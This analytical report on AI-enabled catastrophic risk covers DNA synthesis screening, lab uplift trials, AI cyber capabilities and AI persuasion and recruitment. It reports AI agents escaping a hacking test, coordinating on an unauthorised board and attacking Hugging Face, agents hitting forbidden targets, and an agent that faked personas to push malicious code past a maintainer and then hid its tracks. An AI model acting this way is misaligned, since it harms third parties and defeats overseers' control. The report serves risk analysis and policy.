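In June 2026 Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a strategy for DNA security with the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) restates the strategy's targets for 2030, which include screening by more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines that make it. In realistic tests, 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily, and bad actors should struggle to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

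Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders, each of those catches a dangerous order 90% of the time, and a malicious buyer picks suppliers at random. Each attempt then has a 72% chance of failing (0.8 × 0.9). The chance that three independent attempts all fail is 0.72³, or about 37%, so the buyer has about a 63% chance of getting at least one order filled. If every supplier screens, that chance falls to about 27%.

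Better screening software can't make up for suppliers that don't screen. If 80% of suppliers used software that never missed anything, three attempts to buy dangerous DNA from randomly chosen suppliers would all fail only 51% of the time. Software that misses one dangerous order in ten would block all three attempts more often if every supplier used it.

Reporting and records help because they attach consequences to a failed attempt. If a supplier refuses an order and tells nobody, the buyer can try another supplier, and a buyer who is patient enough will eventually succeed. A report may lead to a police visit or a warning to other suppliers. The table shows the chance that the buyer never gets an order filled, depending on how often a refusal leads to a report that stops the buyer for good.

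| Suppliers that screen | Attempts | Refusals never stop the buyer | Half of refusals do | Every refusal does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Three | 37% | 58% | 72% |
| 80% | Unlimited | 0% | 56% | 72% |
| 100% | Three | 73% | 83% | 90% |
| 100% | Unlimited | 0% | 82% | 90% |

Partial coverage with perfect follow-up does about as well against three attempts as full coverage with no follow-up. Even moderate follow-up removes most of the advantage of continuing to try. If half of refusals stop the buyer, unlimited attempts are barely better than three. The reporting rules are therefore among the more valuable parts of NSTM-6. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they cannot resolve. Monrad and colleagues also want better channels for passing signs of misuse to law enforcement. Records do less to stop an attempt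 in progress, but they give investigators somewhere to start after an outbreak, which may deter people who expect to be traced.

The calculation assumes that the buyer chooses at random. A buyer who knows which suppliers don't screen needs only one attempt, so 80% coverage offers no protection against that buyer. This is why the strategy is meant to keep bad actors uncertain. The public list of Adherent Suppliers undermines that aim because anyone can see which companies are missing from it. Some of those companies may screen anyway, so the list doesn't fully reveal who doesn't screen. But universal coverage would solve the problem more reliably than secrecy.

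The 73% figure also assumes that attempts are independent. If most suppliers use the same screener, when one catches an order, the others probably will too. With full coverage and identical software, all three attempts would fail 90% of the time instead of 73%. But a single flaw in that software would affect the whole industry until somebody fixed it.

### How much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory

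The case for screening would be stronger if AI let many more people use the DNA they ordered. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much AI help increases a person's success at a task. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported the first randomised trial of uplift in a working biology laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to work alone on tasks relevant to producing a virus. Some could use large language models, and the others could use only the internet.

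Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to say much about a difference between the groups. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the interval around that estimate includes no effect. If the estimate is right and the gains multiply, AI would make success on three tasks in a row about 2.7 times as likely, which the trial neither confirms nor rules out.

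A later reanalysis makes this result weaker evidence for the actuator version of the embodiment argument than it first appears. The result seemed to support that version because written advice did not make up for untrained hands. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examines the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 finished the task, so the hands-on work looked like the main obstacle. But many had also asked for wrong materials and then used them. Only 29 people went into their last attempt with both the right materials and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

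If good advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to choose correctly, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and give better answers to badly written questions. But as of October 2026, nobody had published a laboratory trial of beginners using these models.

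Tests on a computer show larger effects. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22% on portions of it, beginners with AI scored 28%, and recent models working alone scored between 55% and 61%. The beginners did much worse than the models they were using, so access to a capable model doesn't guarantee getting the right answer from it. People in industry also see little benefit at the bench so far. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, cited in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory submissions and reporting, and 1% in the wet lab.

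The case for screening holds under either interpretation of the trial. If practical skill is the main barrier, the dangerous people are the few who have it, and many of them would order DNA from the same suppliers as everyone else. Customer checks are less likely to catch them, however, because a trained biologist at a real institution looks legitimate. If bad advice is the main barrier, the number of capable people will grow as models improve. Raising screening coverage from 80% to 100% cuts the chance of success in three attempts from 63% to 27%, which would offset a roughly 2.3-fold increase in the number of people trying. A tenfold increase would require other safeguards as well.

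### Known weaknesses

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, so it may miss a sequence that does the same job but looks different. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in a study published in Science in October 2025. In computer tests, some protein sequences that AI had redesigned evaded the software, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared. That is encouraging, but the fixes depended on researchers finding the gap first and telling the companies, and that work needs continued funding.

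Short sequences are another weakness. Scientists have become better at assembling long stretches of DNA from short pieces, and software that checks each order separately may not flag any of them. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough on its own, and are supporting work on screening shorter ones. Esvelt raised the same concern about the 50-nucleotide threshold in NSTM-6. A lower threshold would require checking more orders and would probably cause more false alarms, because short sequences are more likely to occur in harmless organisms by chance.

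Benchtop synthesizers weaken screening as a chokepoint by moving DNA production out of suppliers' premises. One manufacturer, DNA Script, has announced distributors for its machine in Latin America, South Korea and Japan, and promotes independence from central suppliers as an advantage for researchers who live far from them. Researchers could keep most of that advantage even if the machine needed a screener's approval before making DNA. But Monrad and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines.

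An attacker may also not need synthetic DNA. Gronvall's main worry about NSTM-6 is that it leaves open other ways of making dangerous pathogens, since biologists can alter existing DNA without building it from scratch. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, contained bacteria grown from a laboratory stock, so no DNA supplier could have stopped them. Because attackers could switch to such methods, even perfect screening could prevent only some of the harm from biological attacks. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help whatever the source of an outbreak.

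Monrad and colleagues say they would give priority to other work if technical change made screening less robust than they had hoped. That is a sensible position for a funder, and a reason to look at what else an attacker has to buy or hire.

### Laboratories for hire

The Active Site trial tested whether beginners could do laboratory work themselves, but they might instead pay someone else to do it. Contract research organisations run experiments for clients, and their staff may not know the purpose of the ordinary-looking procedures they carry out. Lee's factory objection has little force against this route, which relies on human workers.

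In an automated laboratory, robots do much of the same work. At Ginkgo Bioworks' Cloud Lab, launched in March 2026, a customer describes a protocol in plain language, an AI agent quotes a price, and the company's machines run the protocol. Discounting robots as a threat should not extend to laboratory robots, because they work in rooms that engineers have arranged around them and so need neither legs nor much dexterity.

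In one such laboratory, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 protein-making reactions over six months, and Ginkgo's robots ran them. The cost of a standard test protein fell from $698 a gram, the best earlier result, to $422, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). People still chose the problem and set the limits of the experiment. They also improved some of the biological ingredients just before the biggest jump in performance, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the model.

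Choosing the next step in a laboratory project is still difficult for AI systems. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real projects up to a decision point and asked each what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria that the researchers drew from the laboratory's actual decisions. The test is small and comes from a company that works on AI for biology, and a low score can mean that an agent picked a reasonable experiment that the laboratory did not choose. But a one-sentence hint often showed that the agents had the relevant knowledge, which suggests that a moderately skilled person working with an agent could do better than either alone.

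Contract and automated laboratories could use the customer checks, reports and records that DNA suppliers use. Screening the orders themselves would be harder, because these laboratories receive procedures, which are more difficult to compare with a list of dangerous ones than DNA sequences are. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on these laboratories and on physical materials such as live pathogens. RAND argues that no single safeguard will be enough, and recommends combining access restrictions, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response.

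The US government has begun to treat automated laboratories as sensitive, though for a different reason. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed rules on US investment in foreign technology. According to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*, the list of prohibited technologies includes laboratory automation and cloud laboratories. The rules would not require cloud laboratories in the US to find out who their customers are.

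## Cyber defence

An attacker can black out a city through the electricity company's own control-room computers, which can already open the circuit breakers. Nothing has to be made first, whereas an attacker who wants a pathogen needs somebody to make it, and a DNA supplier can refuse the order. The actuator version of the embodiment argument therefore does not reduce the risk from cyberattacks.

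### From a computer intrusion to physical harm

Intruders first get into one computer by exploiting a software flaw or deceiving an employee. They then move through the network until they reach something that matters outside it, such as a machine's controller or a hospital's records. They misuse or disable it, and the harm lasts until somebody restores the service.

Stuxnet, a program that security researchers discovered in 2010, reached a network with no internet connection at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Somebody had to carry it in, probably on a USB stick. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have broken about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of those installed. Some press reports put the share at a fifth. Iran replaced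 the broken centrifuges, and there were no known injuries.

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. They had been inside the companies' networks for months. Technicians restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, although repairing the control systems took much longer. A more automated attack on a Kyiv substation a year later cut power for about an hour.

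In June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals, with ransomware, which is software that locks an organisation's data until it pays. Two hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. A year later, the King's College Hospital trust confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption. A long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

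Investigations of individual deaths will miss many deaths that nobody connects to an attack. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, instead studied death rates in US hospitals during ransomware attacks. They estimated that the attacks killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, from 2016 to 2021. This estimate excludes patients outside Medicare and in other countries, but even a total ten times higher would be in the hundreds.

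### What AI systems can now do

All of these attacks needed skilled people. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how far a model could replace them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which would take a human about 20 hours. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

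*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May a newer version finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise could be luck. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial controls, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version never finished that one because it got stuck among the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part.

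Both simulations were easier to attack than a well-defended network, because no defenders were watching and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. That limit may not hold for long, because AI cyber capabilities are improving quickly. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI first estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exceeded the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change.

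By September, OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it has rated so high, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches this level if it can either find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's experts saw Astra break out of a hardened browser and gain full control of a hardened operating system. Neither target was an industrial controller, but OpenAI's lower level, High, already includes models that give meaningful help with industrial intrusions "aimed at real-world effects", according to *Strengthening cyber resilience*.

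Criminals already use weaker models outside the laboratory. From late September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker set AI agents to work on more than 1,200 websites, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere, according to NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, which cites a Reuters investigation. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. The damage may have been slight, as Deere found no sign that the intruders reached sensitive information, and another victim said they had entered only a site with product support pages. More than nine in ten attempts failed, but the whole campaign cost roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each success, so an attacker can afford the failures.

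AI agents, rather than criminals, started the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill when they broke out of the test and attacked the platform. METR's independent investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

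### Consequences for the embodiment argument

The breach is strong evidence against one form of the cognitive version, the claim that a language model cannot pursue a goal through many steps without a person guiding it. A critic can still argue, more narrowly, that the agents did not form their own goal. OpenAI had told them to do well on a test, and the events METR describes can be explained without any other goal.

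The narrower claim may be true, but it justifies discounting the cyber route much less. A system doesn't need aims of its own to be dangerous in this way if an ordinary assigned task can lead to an attack that nobody asked for. How often this happens depends on the model. When OpenAI later recreated the situation without its usual safeguards, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but a company that bases a test on a known incident may fix that behaviour and miss related ones.

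The results above do not affect the actuator version, because the agents moved data between computers and did no physical work. Someone can accept every result and still doubt that AI could run a factory.

### Finding flaws first and giving defenders a head start

The earliest defence is to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for this through Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early use of Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the serious flaws published by 21 notable organisations. The totals were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of this increase may reflect higher spending more than greater skill, since earlier models could perhaps have found many of the same flaws if as much had been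 spent on the search.

Restricting the strongest tools to selected users is a model-level control that stops an attack before it starts. Anthropic first limited Mythos to a few large technology and Wall Street companies, then added 150 organisations in June, according to Insurance Journal (2026). OpenAI is opening Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders.

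Defenders' head start is temporary. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If other developers stay on that trend, defenders have about that long before another developer, perhaps one with looser rules, offers similar skill. The October hacker appeared to have used both China's DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, so restrictions at one developer would have covered only part of the operation.

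Refusals on the public version are also imperfect. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt on Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore also watches for misuse and applies tighter limits to suspicious accounts. As with DNA orders, defenders are better off when an attempt has consequences than when the attacker can simply try again.

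Defenders also have to share the flaws they find. The White House (2026) launched a clearinghouse for this, Gold Eagle, in July. The Treasury and the departments of Homeland Security and Defense run it. It is meant to stop companies from duplicating each other's searches and to tell defenders which flaws to fix first. Participation is voluntary, and FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington think tank, warns that companies will withhold information if sharing it exposes them to lawsuits, antitrust cases or a damaged reputation.

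The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) opposes a state-run clearinghouse. It favours the existing custom, in which researchers report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, and cites Glasswing as a model. Its concerns about speed and about giving officials a view into companies' proprietary systems are reasonable. But the custom works best when the software has an active maintainer and the finder knows whom to tell. A small water company that has never dealt with an AI developer would probably learn more from a public body. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US body with the closest ties to such companies, has no seat on the new White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

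Two bills from September 2026 would extend CISA's work to biotechnology, which is not a separate sector among the 16 that the US government treats as critical infrastructure. The medical device maker Boston Scientific and the drug company Amgen had disclosed cyberattacks in the previous two months (Starks, 2026, *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA*). According to National Law Review, the first bill (H.R. 10569, S. 5502) would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and carry out a plan for protecting biotechnology and biomanufacturing within the existing sectors. The second (H.R. 10568, S. 5522) would have the government treat systems that hold genetic data as critical infrastructure.

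Screening DNA orders depends on secure computers. An intruder who could alter a supplier's software or customer records might get a dangerous order approved. Some cyber defence is therefore also biosecurity, and it would be a mistake to move money from one to the other without checking which systems the cuts would expose.

### Limiting the damage after a break-in

Operators can separate industrial controls from office networks and the internet, so that an intruder who gets into an email account cannot reach a pump. Stuxnet got past such separation, but only because somebody carried it in. Complete separation also prevents engineers from monitoring and repairing equipment remotely, but every remote connection they add is a possible way in. Operators can keep remote monitoring by letting readings flow out while blocking incoming commands.

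If an intruder does reach the controls, staff who can run the equipment by hand can still restore the service. This defence gains the most importance from the actuator version of the argument. The Ukrainian intruders could open breakers remotely but could not stop a technician from closing them, and an AI system without capable robots would be in the same position. If such robots are decades away, trained technicians and manual switches give a company an advantage that better hacking does not remove. Companies can save money by getting rid of both, so anyone persuaded by the embodiment argument should want regulators to require manual operation and regular practice at it, whatever they think about robot controls.

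Backups do a similar job for data. A hospital that can restore its records from copies intruders cannot reach has less reason to pay a ransom and can treat patients sooner. Backups cannot keep stolen records private or repair a damaged centrifuge.

### Who pays for an attack

Liability rules protect against intrusions indirectly, by giving companies a reason to pay for defences. US companies already have duties to maintain reasonable security. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated failure to do so as an unfair or deceptive practice, according to *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden. The firm expects that companies that take weeks to fix a flaw will no longer meet the standard.

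In November 2026, by contrast, the White House task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed, according to Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*. It argued that protections that were reasonable a short time ago may no longer be enough. Accounts differ on who is supposed to benefit. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes options for letting infrastructure companies report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relying on Bloomberg, says that the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the relief would last 12 months, with a possible extension.

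A water company cannot stop an AI developer's agents from escaping, but its report may save the next victim. Relief is reasonable if the company had decent protections and told the authorities quickly. AI developers can prevent their own agents from escaping, and relief would weaken their incentive to do so. CNA reports that OpenAI and other firms often disclosed escapes weeks or months later, in some cases only after outside researchers had found them. Immunity for prompt reports, with penalties for late ones, would do more good than immunity for everyone.

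It isn't clear that developers would be liable even without relief. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, targets people who break in on purpose, and it is hard to say whose purpose counts when an AI agent breaks in unasked. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes lawmakers and lawyers weighing that law against consumer protection rules and new legislation. Business leaders haven't agreed either. At a conference in New York in December, the chief executive of Kraft Heinz wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" for the makers of AI models but did not know who should pay. Google's infrastructure chief asked whether computer manufacturers should answer for harm done with their machines (*AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs*, 2026).

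### Whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers

A common objection to these concerns is that defenders have the same models, often get the best ones first, and can use them to search their own code. For example, Epoch AI reports that Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited library for moving data across the internet, apparently because earlier tools had already found most of the flaws. If software has a limited number of flaws and its maintainers keep removing them, attackers with better models will eventually find little to use.

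But a fix protects nobody until people install it. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least a third of hospital trusts in England, two months after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once fixes were available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using, while mass attacks typically appeared within five days.

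A simple model shows how much faster owners would have to fix vulnerable machines. If they fix half of the remaining ones every h days and attacks begin after T days, the share still exposed at that point is 2^(−T/h). The last two columns assume that owners can never fix 20% of the machines, an invented figure.

| Time to fix half | Exposed if attacks begin after 5 days | Exposed if attacks begin after 1 day | After 5 days, 20% unfixable | After 1 day, 20% unfixable |
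|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 94% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| 7 days | 61% | 91% | 69% | 92% |
| 1 day | 3% | 50% | 23% | 60% |

Only the ratio of T to h matters in the first two columns, so the exposed share stays the same if AI makes both attackers and defenders five times faster. The objection would therefore be right if AI sped up installation as much as attacks. So far, AI has most clearly helped defenders find flaws, which adds work for the people who install fixes. In May, the 21 organisations published about 3.6 times as many serious flaws as their 2025 baseline. A team that could only just keep up with the baseline would have time to fix little more than a quarter of the new number.

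Companies know they have to patch flaws faster. The chief executive of UPS said in December that finding and patching a flaw used to take perhaps seven days, and that "seven days is too long" now. An hour may be realistic for a phone or browser that updates itself, but it usually isn't for a power plant, where operators have to test a fix and schedule a shutdown before they install it.

Old equipment is a harder problem. According to NIST's guide to industrial control security, such systems last 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers. Some outlast the company that made them, which leaves nobody to write fixes. In November 2026, after outages that halted US air travel and disrupted some banking services, the top homeland security official ruled out cyberattacks and blamed ageing computers in need of upgrades, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled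 cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Computers that fail in normal use are unlikely to be more reliable under attack.

Defenders will probably come out ahead in software that updates itself and that a competent team maintains, but attackers have the advantage in old machinery, where an intrusion also does physical damage. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences within a few months. The owner of a 12-year-old controller cannot secure it with patches in that time, but can disconnect the controller from the internet and practise running the plant without it.

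### Whether cyber harm alone could be catastrophic

*AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that an alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June 2026 that AI models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. Overwhelming a company's defences is not in itself a catastrophe. The AI-led intrusions described above reached websites and servers, and the attacks that reached physical systems caused hours-long power cuts or delayed treatment.

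*Business Blackout* (2015), by Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, describes a larger hypothetical attack that damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States, leaving 93 million people without power and costing the economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the worst version. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 left about 10 million people without power, many for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to it. At the same rate, a blackout affecting 93 million people would kill roughly 2,300. The toll could be much higher in a longer blackout during severe cold, and lower in mild weather.

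That would be one of the worst disasters in American history, but a pandemic can kill millions. A cyberattack would need to last far longer, or hit many countries at once, to kill nearly as many people. AI makes an attack on many countries more plausible. The intruders in Ukraine spent months preparing to attack three companies, while one hacker's agents tried more than 1,200 websites in about three weeks. Power stations are much harder targets than websites, but if the number of skilled attackers has been the main limit on simultaneous attacks, that limit is loosening. Electricity companies recover from storms partly by borrowing crews from their neighbours, which doesn't work if the neighbours have lost power too.

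How long a blackout lasts depends mostly on what the attackers break. Technicians can close a breaker in minutes, but a large transformer can take more than a year to replace, and a city without electricity for a year would also lose its water, its hospitals and most of its food supply. It is uncertain whether hackers could destroy enough transformers to cause this, because many have mechanical protection that no computer can switch off. Cyberattacks could also contribute to other threats, for example by taking over fleets of robots. Cyberattacks alone seem able to kill thousands by causing fairly ordinary failures, but millions only if a wide area loses equipment that takes years to replace. A funder worried mainly about millions of deaths should look at spare transformers and mechanical protection before paying for another search for software flaws.

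## Limits on persuasion and on the recruitment of people

Unlike a power company's circuit breakers, most doors, parcels and laboratory benches are not connected to a computer. According to the actuator version of the embodiment argument, an AI system can act on them only through a person. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from PAISI, a new nonprofit that works on robots, accepts this for now and predicts that today's leading AI systems would more easily get a person to do a physical task than control a robot to do it.

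Displacement should therefore add more weight to persuasion and recruitment than to the other routes. The risk of counting the same attackers twice is smaller here, because there are almost no recorded cases of AI systems recruiting people on their own.

Persuasion includes changing many people's opinions, steering one vulnerable person, and recruiting someone to do a task by hiring or deceiving them. Recruitment most directly helps an AI system that has no robot body, because the recruit can do physical work for it. A chatbot that makes a million voters slightly less supportive of a tax has not gained anyone to do that work.

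### Changing many people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, online participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters.

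The fourth experiment measured what participants did after the chat, when they could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems seem to win by writing more and faster. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems lost their lead over the debaters, although by then the debaters had also practised against them.

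An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in Science), supports the same conclusion. It tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Giving it personal information about the listener added less than half a percentage point on average. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly could not tell which claims were false.

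In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on participants' opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations had vanished. The participants were also paid volunteers who typically chatted for about 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a campaign's chatbot. A well-timed campaign could still matter in a close election. But persuading people to give a few pence to a respected charity is weak evidence that an AI system could talk somebody into doing something dangerous.

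### Steering one vulnerable person

In March 2026, the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old man from Florida, sued Google over his son's death. O'Brien (2026) describes the allegations in *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*. According to the lawsuit, Gavalas came to believe that Google's Gemini chatbot was his conscious wife, trapped in a warehouse near Miami International Airport. In late September 2025, he allegedly went to the area in tactical gear, armed with knives, to intercept a truck.

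Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* adds that the truck was supposed to be carrying a humanoid robot, and that Gemini allegedly told Gavalas to leave no witnesses. The Miami Herald says the site was a storage centre in Doral and that the chatbot allegedly meant to inhabit the robot. No truck came, and Gavalas killed himself a few days later. Google says that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, and that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line.

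If the allegations are true, Gemini sent an armed man to get it a robot body. That supports the claim that an AI system without a body can use people to act physically. It doesn't show that Gemini had a plan, because a model that merely kept extending a user's fantasy could have produced the same instructions, and the truck may never have existed. With or without a plan, anyone who happened to drive a truck past that day would have been in danger. Neither version of the embodiment argument gives a reason to discount such a case.

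The company is unusually well placed to intervene here because it has the whole conversation and the user keeps coming back. In a mass campaign, by contrast, each chat may look like an ordinary political argument.

### Hiring or deceiving someone to do a task

In July 2026, AISI ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It gave the models access to the open internet and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

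In the most serious case, the agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

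AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone or to leave people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI also cannot tell how far the agent thought the people were part of a fictional test. The incident is good evidence that a current model may try to manipulate strangers while pursuing an assigned goal, but poor evidence of how often that would work, because the attempts failed. AISI thinks several of them nearly succeeded.

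An AI system can also offer people money. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a company profile, claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, or about four cents per user. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups by July. But work on the site was hard to find. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

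Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site that February. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software, though a person could have been directing any of them. One asked someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Seven came from an automated service that paid people to phone an organisation and send the answers to a computer. Other listings were plainly abusive, including one that offered $60 an hour for impersonating someone in job interviews. But posters had filled at most 295 of the 12,049 places they advertised.

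YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 tasks in a snapshot from 31 May and found that 48.5% required physical action. The share was 75% among the 72 tasks whose posters carried an agent or bot label. Nobody had verified those labels, and the 72 tasks came from only 20 names, so the difference may not mean much. Posters had already cancelled more than half of the 779 tasks.

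An AI system could thus hire plenty of people to do physical tasks, at a median price of about $25. Few systems seem to be using people for anything important yet.

### Whether disclosure helps

The table shows how far the main controls reach.

| Control | Opinions of many people | One vulnerable person | Recruitment for a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on manipulative AI | Only where significant harm is likely | Yes, where the system's manipulation causes the harm | Covers harmful deception, but not an honest job offer |
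| Label identifying the AI | Almost no effect in tests | Little, if the user already knows | Tells a worker that software is hiring |
| Disclosure of purpose | Halved the effect in one test | Untested | Helps only if the stated purpose is true |
| Companion-chatbot rules | None | Crisis referrals and reminders | None |
| Developers' manipulation thresholds | Strong models from some firms | Strong models from some firms | Strong models from some firms |
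| Identity and payment checks on hirers | None | None | Paid tasks only |

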